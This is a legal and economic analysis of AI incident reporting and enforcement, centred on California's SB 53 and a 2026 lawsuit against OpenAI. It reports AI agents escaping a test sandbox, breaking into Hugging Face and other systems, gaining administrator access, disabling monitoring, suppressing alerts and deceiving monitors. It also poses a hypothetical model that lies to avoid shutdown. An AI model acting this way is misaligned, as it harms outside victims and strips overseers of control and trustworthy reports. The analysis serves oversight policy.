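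OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Confidentiality can protect an investigation and a company's reputation, but it left other developers without knowing how the state would interpret an ambiguous promise.

The Midas Project could make its claim only because OpenAI published a fairly candid report. A shorter report that didn't mention the monitoring or the framework's wording would have given it much less evidence. The disputed clause concerned internal use, but OpenAI discussed it in a report about a model it was releasing. If the company had used the model only internally, outsiders might never have learned that there was anything to dispute.

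### Incidents that came to light months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. Also in September, Google confirmed an incident that had happened in May.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done, and then took more time to tell the government. A strict penalty for late reporting can shorten only the second delay, because the deadline usually starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Google's case, the gap between May and September could reflect late discovery, a slow investigation or a decision to wait.

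A deadline that starts at discovery can favor a developer that monitors its agents less. Suppose agents at two developers cause similar incidents on 1 June, and the law requires a report within 15 days of discovery. The first developer reviews its logs every week, discovers its incident on 8 June and must report it by 23 June. The second reviews its logs every three months, discovers its incident on 31 August and has until 15 September. If both report on 1 September, the first is 70 days late and owes a penalty, while the second has met its deadline.

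Connecticut's attorney general counts the deadline for reporting a data breach from the first sign of suspicious activity. A similar rule for AI incidents would stop a developer from gaining time by investigating slowly, but it would not help if the developer never checked its logs. A legislature could instead count from when a reasonable developer would have discovered the incident, but that would bring back much of the difficulty of proving negligence. If developers had a separate duty to review their logs at fixed intervals, a breach of that duty would be easier to prove, although a regulator could not detect it from outside either.

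California's law might not have required a report of an incident like the Medicare one, even if it had happened there. If nobody was hurt, opening confidential files would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A strict penalty for failing to report has no effect on incidents that developers don't have to report.

Regulators are more likely to learn about incidents that affect outsiders, because the victims can notice and complain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand answers and said that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If a model disables its developer's monitoring during an internal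 project, there may be no victim to complain. A state that has received no report from that developer can't tell whether the developer had nothing to report or broke the law, just as the Cornell students couldn't tell when they found no audit on a website.

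## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI show?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state is using two broad, older laws and can win at least part of the case without proving intent, but much of its evidence comes from OpenAI. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, mentions no response from OpenAI in court.

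### The attack and the investigation

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately removes the safeguards that its public models have when it experiments, so containing the agents depends on the test environment and the company's monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

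OpenAI and others have since found similar incidents. The state lists intrusions into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator access.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

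### What the state claims and wants

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also objects to OpenAI letting its agents enter other organizations' systems.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. A typical case is a factory that pollutes a neighborhood's air. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state cited possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI could reply that those attacks never happened and that the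 known intrusions affected a limited number of organizations.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return any money it obtained unfairly and pay civil penalties.

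### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Pusateri said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

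The first part of this reply has support. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If several developers with different safeguards had the same problem, it may be hard to prevent, which would make OpenAI's failure look less careless. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may not be the only company he sues. OpenAI also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which was within its control even if the agents were unpredictable.

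The two sides' accounts of OpenAI's openness can both be true, because a company can publish a detailed report on one attack and still refuse to answer questions about 80 other incidents.

### Does the lawsuit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials stop a nuisance. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do the reports from NPR, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times.

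SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice. It is unclear whether California is using SB 53 this way. The closest allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking one of those policies would violate SB 53 if OpenAI had included it in its published frontier AI framework. SB 53 would not make a purely internal policy binding, but the state could use the policy as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

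The older law has some advantages for the attorney general. It has no general equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements. It also lets a court order a company to change its practices, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. But the older law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

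No court has applied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the July attack. The analysis below applies the definition to the facts OpenAI and the state have made public.

| Type of incident under SB 53 | Does the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No, because nobody has reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, unless the damage was far greater than anyone has reported |
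| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days, but nobody has reported the injuries or large-scale damage that the first three categories require, so the state would have to rely on the remaining category, deception. An agent can defeat its developer's controls by escaping through a flaw in its test environment without deceiving anyone, so the state would need evidence that the agents hid what they were doing. The Associated Press reported that the state alleges OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but the state would have to connect that general claim to the July attack.

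OpenAI could also argue that SB 53 excludes the behavior because it occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The state would reply that the evaluation tested hacking ability, not whether agents deceive OpenAI. OpenAI's own statements would help the state argue that the risk was catastrophic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

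A later discovery may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to prove a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Why the state says OpenAI acted "knowingly"

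The Unfair Competition Law doesn't generally require proof of intent, but what the state has to prove depends on which kind of practice it alleges:

- **Fraudulent.** The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI knew they were false or that anyone relied on them.
- **Unfair.** Courts have used several tests, and one of them weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. None of the weighing depends on proof that the company meant to cause harm.
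- **Unlawful.** The state has to prove a breach of the predicate law, including any state of mind that law requires. For example, most offences in California's main computer crime law require a person to act "knowingly". If the state used that law, OpenAI could answer that it didn't know its agents were inside Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it.

The state nevertheless says in the first substantive paragraph of its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly". A court that sets a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law must consider whether the misconduct was willful, along with its seriousness, how long it lasted and the company's assets. Evidence of knowledge could therefore raise the penalty, even though the state doesn't need it to win.

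Knowledge may matter more for the nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI might argue that the state must likewise prove the company knew of the danger. The state could point to the warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks that OpenAI has been giving for nearly a decade.

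The state claims that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment anyway. It doesn't claim that OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so in the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, its claim is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. The allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs also covers negligence. A court could find recklessness or negligence without undermining the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

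### How the number of violations determines the penalty

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state has reserved the right to add up to 100 others. The total depends mostly on what the court counts as one violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
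|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading assurance (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. The developer in the earlier example saved that much in about a week by skipping its tests. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million each, 80 violations would cost $80 million, but most of these incidents may not violate SB 53.

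Even the count of 80 is uncertain. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", while OpenAI admitted to losing control during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases, but they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that broke a rule without leaving OpenAI's computers may have harmed no outsider, and OpenAI would argue that this isn't an unfair business practice.

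The state has a stronger case for a large penalty based on OpenAI's public statements, because one misleading assurance can reach many people. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties that California had won against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on false advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, and the appeals court left about 240,000 violations in place. The number of violations therefore mattered much more than the amount for each one. To win a similar penalty against OpenAI, California would have to prove how many misleading statements the company made or how many people they reached.

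A court order could affect OpenAI more than the penalty. If the order required OpenAI to rebuild its test environments and monitor every agent, the work could easily cost more than $400,000. If OpenAI intentionally violated the order, it could face a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

The Unfair Competition Law did not require Bonta to give OpenAI time to correct its practices before he sued. Under a law like Texas's, OpenAI might have argued that it cured any violation by strengthening its safeguards after July. In California, it can use those improvements to argue for a smaller penalty or a narrower order, but they don't cancel any earlier violation.

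### What the 80 incidents mean for enforcement

NPR reported that OpenAI's figure is higher than both the number of incidents it had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found. Without OpenAI's admission, the state would have known about fewer incidents. The California Attorney General says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and that the extent of any violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

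The state is missing two kinds of information. The first is information that OpenAI has and the state doesn't, which the state can try to get through subpoenas, court orders and employees. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which would close off another source.

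But OpenAI may not know the full number either. It says it learned about its most serious incident from the victim, and some of its agents were able to switch off monitoring. If its monitoring caught half of all losses of control, 80 known incidents would imply about 160 in total, or about 800 if it caught one in ten. A subpoena can't reveal an incident that OpenAI never noticed and has no record of.

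This also makes it hard to compare developers. A competitor that lost control of its agents just as often but monitored them less closely might record only five incidents. At $2,500 per incident, its maximum penalty would be $12,500, compared with $200,000 for OpenAI's 80. A strict penalty for each recorded incident would therefore favor developers that monitor less, as does a reporting deadline that starts at discovery. The order California wants would address this by requiring monitoring, but only at OpenAI.

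## How can the law get developers to reveal their own breaches?

A law can encourage developers to report their own breaches by setting the penalty for a self-reported breach below what the developer could expect to pay if it stayed silent. The discount has to be very large when detection is unlikely, and it can't get a developer to report a breach it never noticed. Developers therefore also need a reason to look for breaches, but both intent-based and strict penalties can discourage them from looking.

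### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If a penalty requires proof that a developer knew of a breach, the developer can avoid the penalty by not finding out. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a manager who is aware of a high probability that a test crashed counts as knowing that it did. But that rule doesn't cover a company that never checks its tests, because nobody there has grounds for suspicion. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance.

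California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers a small incentive to assess their risks less often. It requires them to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. If a developer's framework promises an assessment every quarter, skipping one is a breach, but the developer can promise fewer.

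Strict penalties can also discourage monitoring because monitoring produces evidence of the crimes it fails to prevent. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), which concerns companies that are liable for their employees' crimes even if the company took care. If the extra evidence costs the company more than it saves by preventing crimes, the company is better off monitoring less.

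The checking system in the earlier example was worth buying because it left the detection probability unchanged. Suppose instead that monitoring halves the number of accidental breaches but leaves logs that make each one four times as likely to be punished:

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach each quarter | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that the state finds and proves it | 5% | 20% |
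| Expected penalty, with a fine of $60 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |

Monitoring doubles the developer's expected penalty, even before the cost of the monitoring system. Doubling the fine to $120 million would increase the added expected penalty from $1.2 million to $2.4 million, making monitoring even less attractive.

Arlen and Reinier Kraakman's remedy, proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), is to keep a strict penalty but reduce it for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate with the government. In the example, suppose the system costs $200,000 a quarter and a developer that reports an accidental breach pays $4 million. Monitoring and reporting would then cost the developer $1 million a quarter on average, less than the $1.2 million it expects to pay if it doesn't monitor. It would also have a strong reason to report, because hiding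 a breach it had logged would cost it $12 million on average.

### When should a reporting deadline start?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". An article published by Mondaq advised companies' lawyers to define it themselves. A cautious company might count from the day an engineer first suspects an incident, while another might wait until a committee has confirmed that the incident meets every part of the legal definition. A California Assembly committee's analysis described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. Counting from the incident would remove any advantage from discovering it late, but would penalize a developer for missing a deadline it had no way of knowing about.

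New York and Illinois start the clock earlier than a developer's formal conclusion:

| State | What starts the deadline | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

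The New York rule comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois rule. New York's governor had proposed a 15-day deadline like California's, with reports required only for definite incidents, but legislators won the stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025).

Suppose that on 3 June an engineer reads logs that show a model lying to its developer to avoid being shut down. The logs support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, and a committee confirms the incident on 20 June. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on 6 June. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it, so it had until 5 July.

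Even under the stricter rule, the time limit doesn't start to run if nobody reads the logs. If one engineer knows that the model switched off its monitoring and another knows that it lied about why, neither has enough facts for a reasonable belief. A court would have to decide whether to combine their knowledge, as it would under a law that penalizes knowing breaches.

A lower threshold will also lead developers to report events that turn out not to be incidents. All three states let developers amend their reports, which makes it easier to file before the facts are certain.

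### How much should a self-reporter pay?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can get violators to confess without weakening deterrence. Let *p* be the detection probability, *F* the fine for a violator that the regulator catches and *r* the charge for one that reports itself. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer that stays silent expects to pay *pF*.
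2. It will therefore report if *r* ≤ *pF*.
3. Before committing a breach, it compares what it would save, *c*, with the cheaper of the two options. It commits the breach if *c* is at least as large as the smaller of *r* and *pF*.
4. If the regulator sets *r* equal to *pF*, the smaller of the two is still *pF*. The same developers commit breaches as before, but now they report them.

Suppose the fine for skipping tests is $60 million and the probability of detection is 10 percent. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $6 million, so it has a reason to report itself if the regulator charges self-reporters $5.9 million. Deterrence is almost the same, because the lower charge makes skipping tests newly profitable only for developers that would save between $5.9 million and $6 million by doing so.

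The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to examine developers that have confessed. Suppose four of 10 developers accidentally miss their tests each quarter, and an examination costs $500,000. Without self-reporting, examining 10 percent of developers costs an average of $500,000 a quarter. With self-reporting, the regulator examines 10 percent of the six that reported nothing, which lowers the average to $300,000. The developers that report also get certainty, since they pay $5.9 million instead of risking a $60 million fine.

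These savings disappear if handling confessions is too expensive. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator has to collect a payment from every self-reporter, rather than only from the one violator in ten it would otherwise have caught. With the numbers above, self-reporting saves money only if collecting each payment costs less than about $56,000. Inviting formal confessions to trivial breaches therefore makes little sense.

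California's low penalty leaves little room for a self-reporting discount. If the maximum is $1 million and the probability of detection is 10 percent, a developer will report itself only if it expects to pay less than $100,000. At 1 percent, the limit is $10,000. SB 53 provides no discount, although a court can treat a self-reported breach as less severe.

Suppose a developer realizes in June that it should have reported an incident in March. If it files now, it proves its own breach and could owe up to $1 million, but if it stays silent, it has perhaps a 1 percent chance of being caught. The report also becomes more embarrassing the longer the developer waits. A low, published charge for late reports of incidents the state didn't already know about would give the developer a reason to file.

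### Who would still stay silent?

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why some violators don't report. The discount may be too small, violators may not know about their breach or may underestimate the penalty, and some may know that the regulator is unlikely to catch them.

The last reason matters most for a frontier developer, because it knows much more than the regulator about how well it has hidden a breach. Suppose the regulator charges self-reporters $5.9 million because it catches 10 percent of breaches on average. A developer that has told many people about a breach may estimate the risk of being caught at 30 percent. It expects to pay $18 million if it stays silent, so it will report. A developer whose breach left one log file on an internal server may estimate the risk at 1 percent and expect to pay $600,000, so it will stay silent. The regulator would receive reports mainly of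 the breaches it was most likely to discover anyway.

A developer could also confess to something small to distract the regulator from something large. Kaplow and Shavell solve this by making the chance of an examination depend on what a violator reports. If the highest charge for self-reporters is *R*, the maximum fine is *F*, and a developer has reported a breach with a charge of *r*, the regulator should examine it with probability

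(*R* − *r*) / (*F* − *r*).

With *R* at $6 million and *F* at $60 million, the regulator examines 10 percent of developers that report nothing. If a developer confesses to a breach that carries a $1 million charge, its probability of being examined falls only to 8.5 percent. The probability falls to zero if it confesses to the most serious kind of breach, since it then has nothing worse to hide. The regulator should therefore still examine some developers that admit only to minor breaches, such as filing a form late.

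### The value of early repair

Robert Innes's *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) identifies another benefit of self-reporting. Under ordinary enforcement, a violator may repair the damage only if caught, but a regulator can require everyone who self-reports to repair it. Suppose 10 developers each have a security flaw that will cause $20 million in harm unless they fix it for $3 million. A regulator that finds one of the 10 flaws prevents $20 million in harm. If all 10 developers report and fix their flaws, they prevent $200 million in harm at a cost of $30 million.

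Repairs also make reporting more expensive for the developer, as do investigations and delayed launches. Let *L* be these extra costs, and suppose that a developer also pays them if the regulator catches it. Reporting then costs *r* + *L*, while silence costs *p*(*F* + *L*) on average, so the developer reports only if

*r* ≤ *pF* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the fine is $60 million, the chance of detection is 10 percent and the repair costs $3 million, the charge for developers who report themselves has to fall from $6 million to $3.3 million. This lower charge still deters breaches because the developer pays $6.3 million in total, including the repair. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and the same chance of detection, a developer would stay silent even if reporting carried no penalty, unless the repair cost less than about $111,000.

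Keeping reports confidential reduces some of the harm that reporting does to a developer. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so customers and rivals don't automatically learn about an incident when a developer reports it. But the exemption doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence.

### Cure rights for self-reporters

If every developer that receives notice has a right to cure its breach, developers have a reason to stay silent, because they can keep what they saved by not complying before the notice arrived. Limiting the right to developers that report a breach before they receive notice means that those that stay silent risk the full fine.

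Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a quarter's tests and then starts testing again. The fine is $60 million:

| Who can cure | Result if the regulator finds the breach first | Result if the developer reports it first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone after notice, for free | Gains $5 million | Gains $5 million |
| Self-reporters only, for free | Loses $55 million | Gains $5 million |
| Self-reporters only, if they repay what they saved | Loses $55 million | Breaks even |

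Letting developers cure self-reported breaches without paying anything is still too generous, because a developer could deliberately skip its tests, report the breach at the end of the quarter and keep the $5 million it saved. Making it repay the savings removes the profit. The developer will still prefer to report, since $5 million is less than the $6 million it expects to pay for staying silent.

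The right should also end once the regulator is close to discovering the breach. Otherwise a developer could wait for a subpoena and then disclose what it would soon have to hand over anyway. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the authorities have little evidence, and a small one when they already have a lot.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The best-known real example is the EPA's Audit Policy, which the agency introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000. A company that meets all its conditions pays none of the penalty for the gravity of a violation, although the EPA can still collect what the company saved by not complying. The main conditions are that the company:

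- found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system
- found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required
- reported it within 21 days of discovery, before the EPA or someone else was likely to find it
- corrected it, normally within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another one
- had not recently committed the same or a closely related violation
- had not caused serious actual harm or an imminent and substantial danger.

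A company that found the violation by chance, but meets the other conditions, gets a 75 percent reduction instead, so the policy rewards companies for looking for violations as well as for reporting them. The 21 days start at discovery, which the policy defines as the moment when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis to believe that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by sending the question to a committee.

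*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies had disclosed under the policy with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned reporting and record-keeping than pollution. The theory predicts this pattern if companies confess when the consequences are minor and stay silent about serious violations that are hard to detect. But companies that audit themselves may also have fewer serious violations to report, and a comparison of known violations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

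Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more favorable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than similar facilities that had not. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities less often. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, because a manager who has already decided to clean up a plant is more likely to report its violations. But the results do suggest that self-reports can help a regulator identify companies that are trying to comply.

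The two studies are compatible. A company that reports its own paperwork violation may well be more careful than its competitors, while companies with the worst violations don't come forward at all. For frontier AI, the second group matters more. The EPA also had inspectors and pollution data to catch companies that stayed silent. If an attorney general offered AI developers the same discount without a similar way to catch those who stayed silent, the office would probably receive many reports of late forms and few of deceptive models.

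### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can discover a breach that the attorney general would have no reason to suspect. A developer that refuses to hire one commits a separate breach, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone, according to National Law Review. The state can easily check whether a developer has hired an auditor, even when the underlying breach is well hidden.

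The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed ten days before the legislature completed the final bill, describes how the audit would work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can require it to read them on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
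3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state.

Mandatory audits partly avoid the problem Arlen identified, because a developer can't protect itself by choosing not to audit. But it can still keep fewer records for the auditor to read. The attorney general also receives only the redacted report, and a developer could try to redact the description of a security failure on cybersecurity grounds.

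The best evidence about auditors comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

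Illinois bans the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again next year. The Gujarat results suggest that the state should choose the auditor, or at least recheck some of the work. Rechecking a safety test is harder than measuring pollution, because there are few accepted standards for what the test should show. Ziosi and colleagues say California, which requires no audits, needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

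Audits also can't make up for a fine that is lower than what a breach saves.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about a breach long before a regulator could. Suppose 20 people know that a developer skipped its tests, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per quarter of telling the state. The chance that at least one tells in a given quarter is 33 percent. A developer can lower that chance by telling fewer people. If only three know, it falls to 6 percent.

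In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

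SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. A developer can't retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

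The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who learns that the company skipped a promised test isn't covered, although California's general whistleblower law can protect her if she reports a violation. If she sees something dangerous that doesn't break any law, such as a model that has learned to hide its abilities during tests, she may have no protection. The act also doesn't protect contractors or disclosures to journalists.

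Illinois has stronger requirements for internal reporting than California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have to rely on general employment law. Whistleblower protections don't help if a model hides its behavior from every employee.

### Duties to keep records

A duty to keep records makes a missing record a breach in itself. If the law requires a developer to keep a log of every safety test for five years, an attorney general who finds no log for a launch can seek a strict penalty without proving that the developer skipped the test.

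The penalty for a missing log must be at least as large as the penalty for the breach it could reveal. If the penalty is $60 million for skipping a test and $1 million for losing a log, a developer that skipped the test has an incentive to delete the log. Insurance may strengthen that incentive, since Trout notes that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information to avoid liability.

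Current record-keeping duties are limited. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the redacted information for five years, but it doesn't have to keep test results or logs of what its agents do. The Illinois amendment requires a developer to keep its full audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. Because "deploy" means making a model available to outsiders, it is unclear how long a developer must keep the report if it only ever uses the model internally.

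Aviation has much stricter rules. Its software standards require documentation throughout a program's development, which lets regulators trace how engineers specified and tested it. Kierans and colleagues argue that these rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but they don't measure that effect. Aviation regulators can also refuse to certify an aircraft, which gives manufacturers a much stronger reason to produce the documents than a fine would.

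A strict penalty for gaps in logs will sometimes punish a developer for an ordinary computer failure. It could also punish one whose model deleted the logs, as OpenAI's agents might have been able to do after they disabled monitoring. A developer could reduce both risks by automatically sending a copy of its logs to an outside custodian. The law could also lower the penalty for gaps reported within a few days, which would give developers a reason to check their logs. Even complete logs may be misleading if the developer chose not to record the most important events.

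### Shifting the burden of proof

A legislature could also require the developer to prove that it complied. The attorney general would show that the developer launched a model after promising to test it, and the developer would then have to prove that it ran the test. If neither side had evidence of whether the test was run, the developer would lose.

SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof in a similar way for whistleblowers. An employee who sues over a dismissal first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to it. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The penalty clause doesn't shift the burden for safety breaches.

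Kaplow and Shavell's treatment of mistakes shows when shifting the burden improves deterrence. Let *m* be the chance that an examination clears a developer that broke the law, and *e* the chance that it wrongly finds a breach by one that complied. A developer then breaks the law if it saves at least

*pF*(1 − *m* − *e*).

Suppose the fine is $60 million, the regulator examines 10 percent of developers, and half of the guilty ones it examines escape for lack of evidence. The penalty then deters only breaches that save less than $3 million. If shifting the burden of proof means that only 5 percent of guilty developers escape, but 5 percent of innocent ones can't prove their innocence, the figure rises to $5.4 million, which is enough to deter a developer from skipping tests that cost $5 million. But an innocent developer now expects to pay $300,000 a quarter in mistaken fines.

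There is little direct evidence of how companies respond to this kind of rule. The closest example in regulatory law is Canada's due-diligence defence, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.

Shifting the burden of proof works best for a specific event that should have left a record, such as a promised test. It works badly for unreported incidents, because a developer can hardly prove that none of its agents deceived it last year. The attorney general also needs a reason to bring the case. A duty to keep records would make the shift fairer, since a developer would know before each launch what evidence it might later have to produce.

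## Which breaches should get time to be corrected?

A cure period suits a breach that the developer can fully repair, that does little damage in the meantime and that the regulator would soon notice anyway. A document published two weeks late fits that description, but the theft of a model's weights does not.

### Four tests for a cure period

A legislature can sort breaches by asking four questions:

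1. Can later compliance undo the harm?
2. Does the harm grow while the developer corrects the breach?
3. Was the duty clear?
4. Would the regulator probably find a first breach?

A late act should count as cured if nobody needed it in the meantime, even though it can no longer be done on time. If a developer registers two weeks late and the state had no reason to contact it during those weeks, the delay did no harm. Texas sets much higher penalties for incurable violations than for curable ones but leaves courts to decide which violations are curable. A statute could avoid disputes over this by listing the curable breaches.

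If a breach does more harm the longer it continues, the cure period has to be shorter than the time the harm takes to become serious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and a 60-day cure period is 24 times as long as that.

A developer that misread an unclear duty needs an explanation, which a notice provides. But a cure period doesn't help if nothing is left to correct. In that case, a good-faith exception or a smaller penalty protects the developer better.

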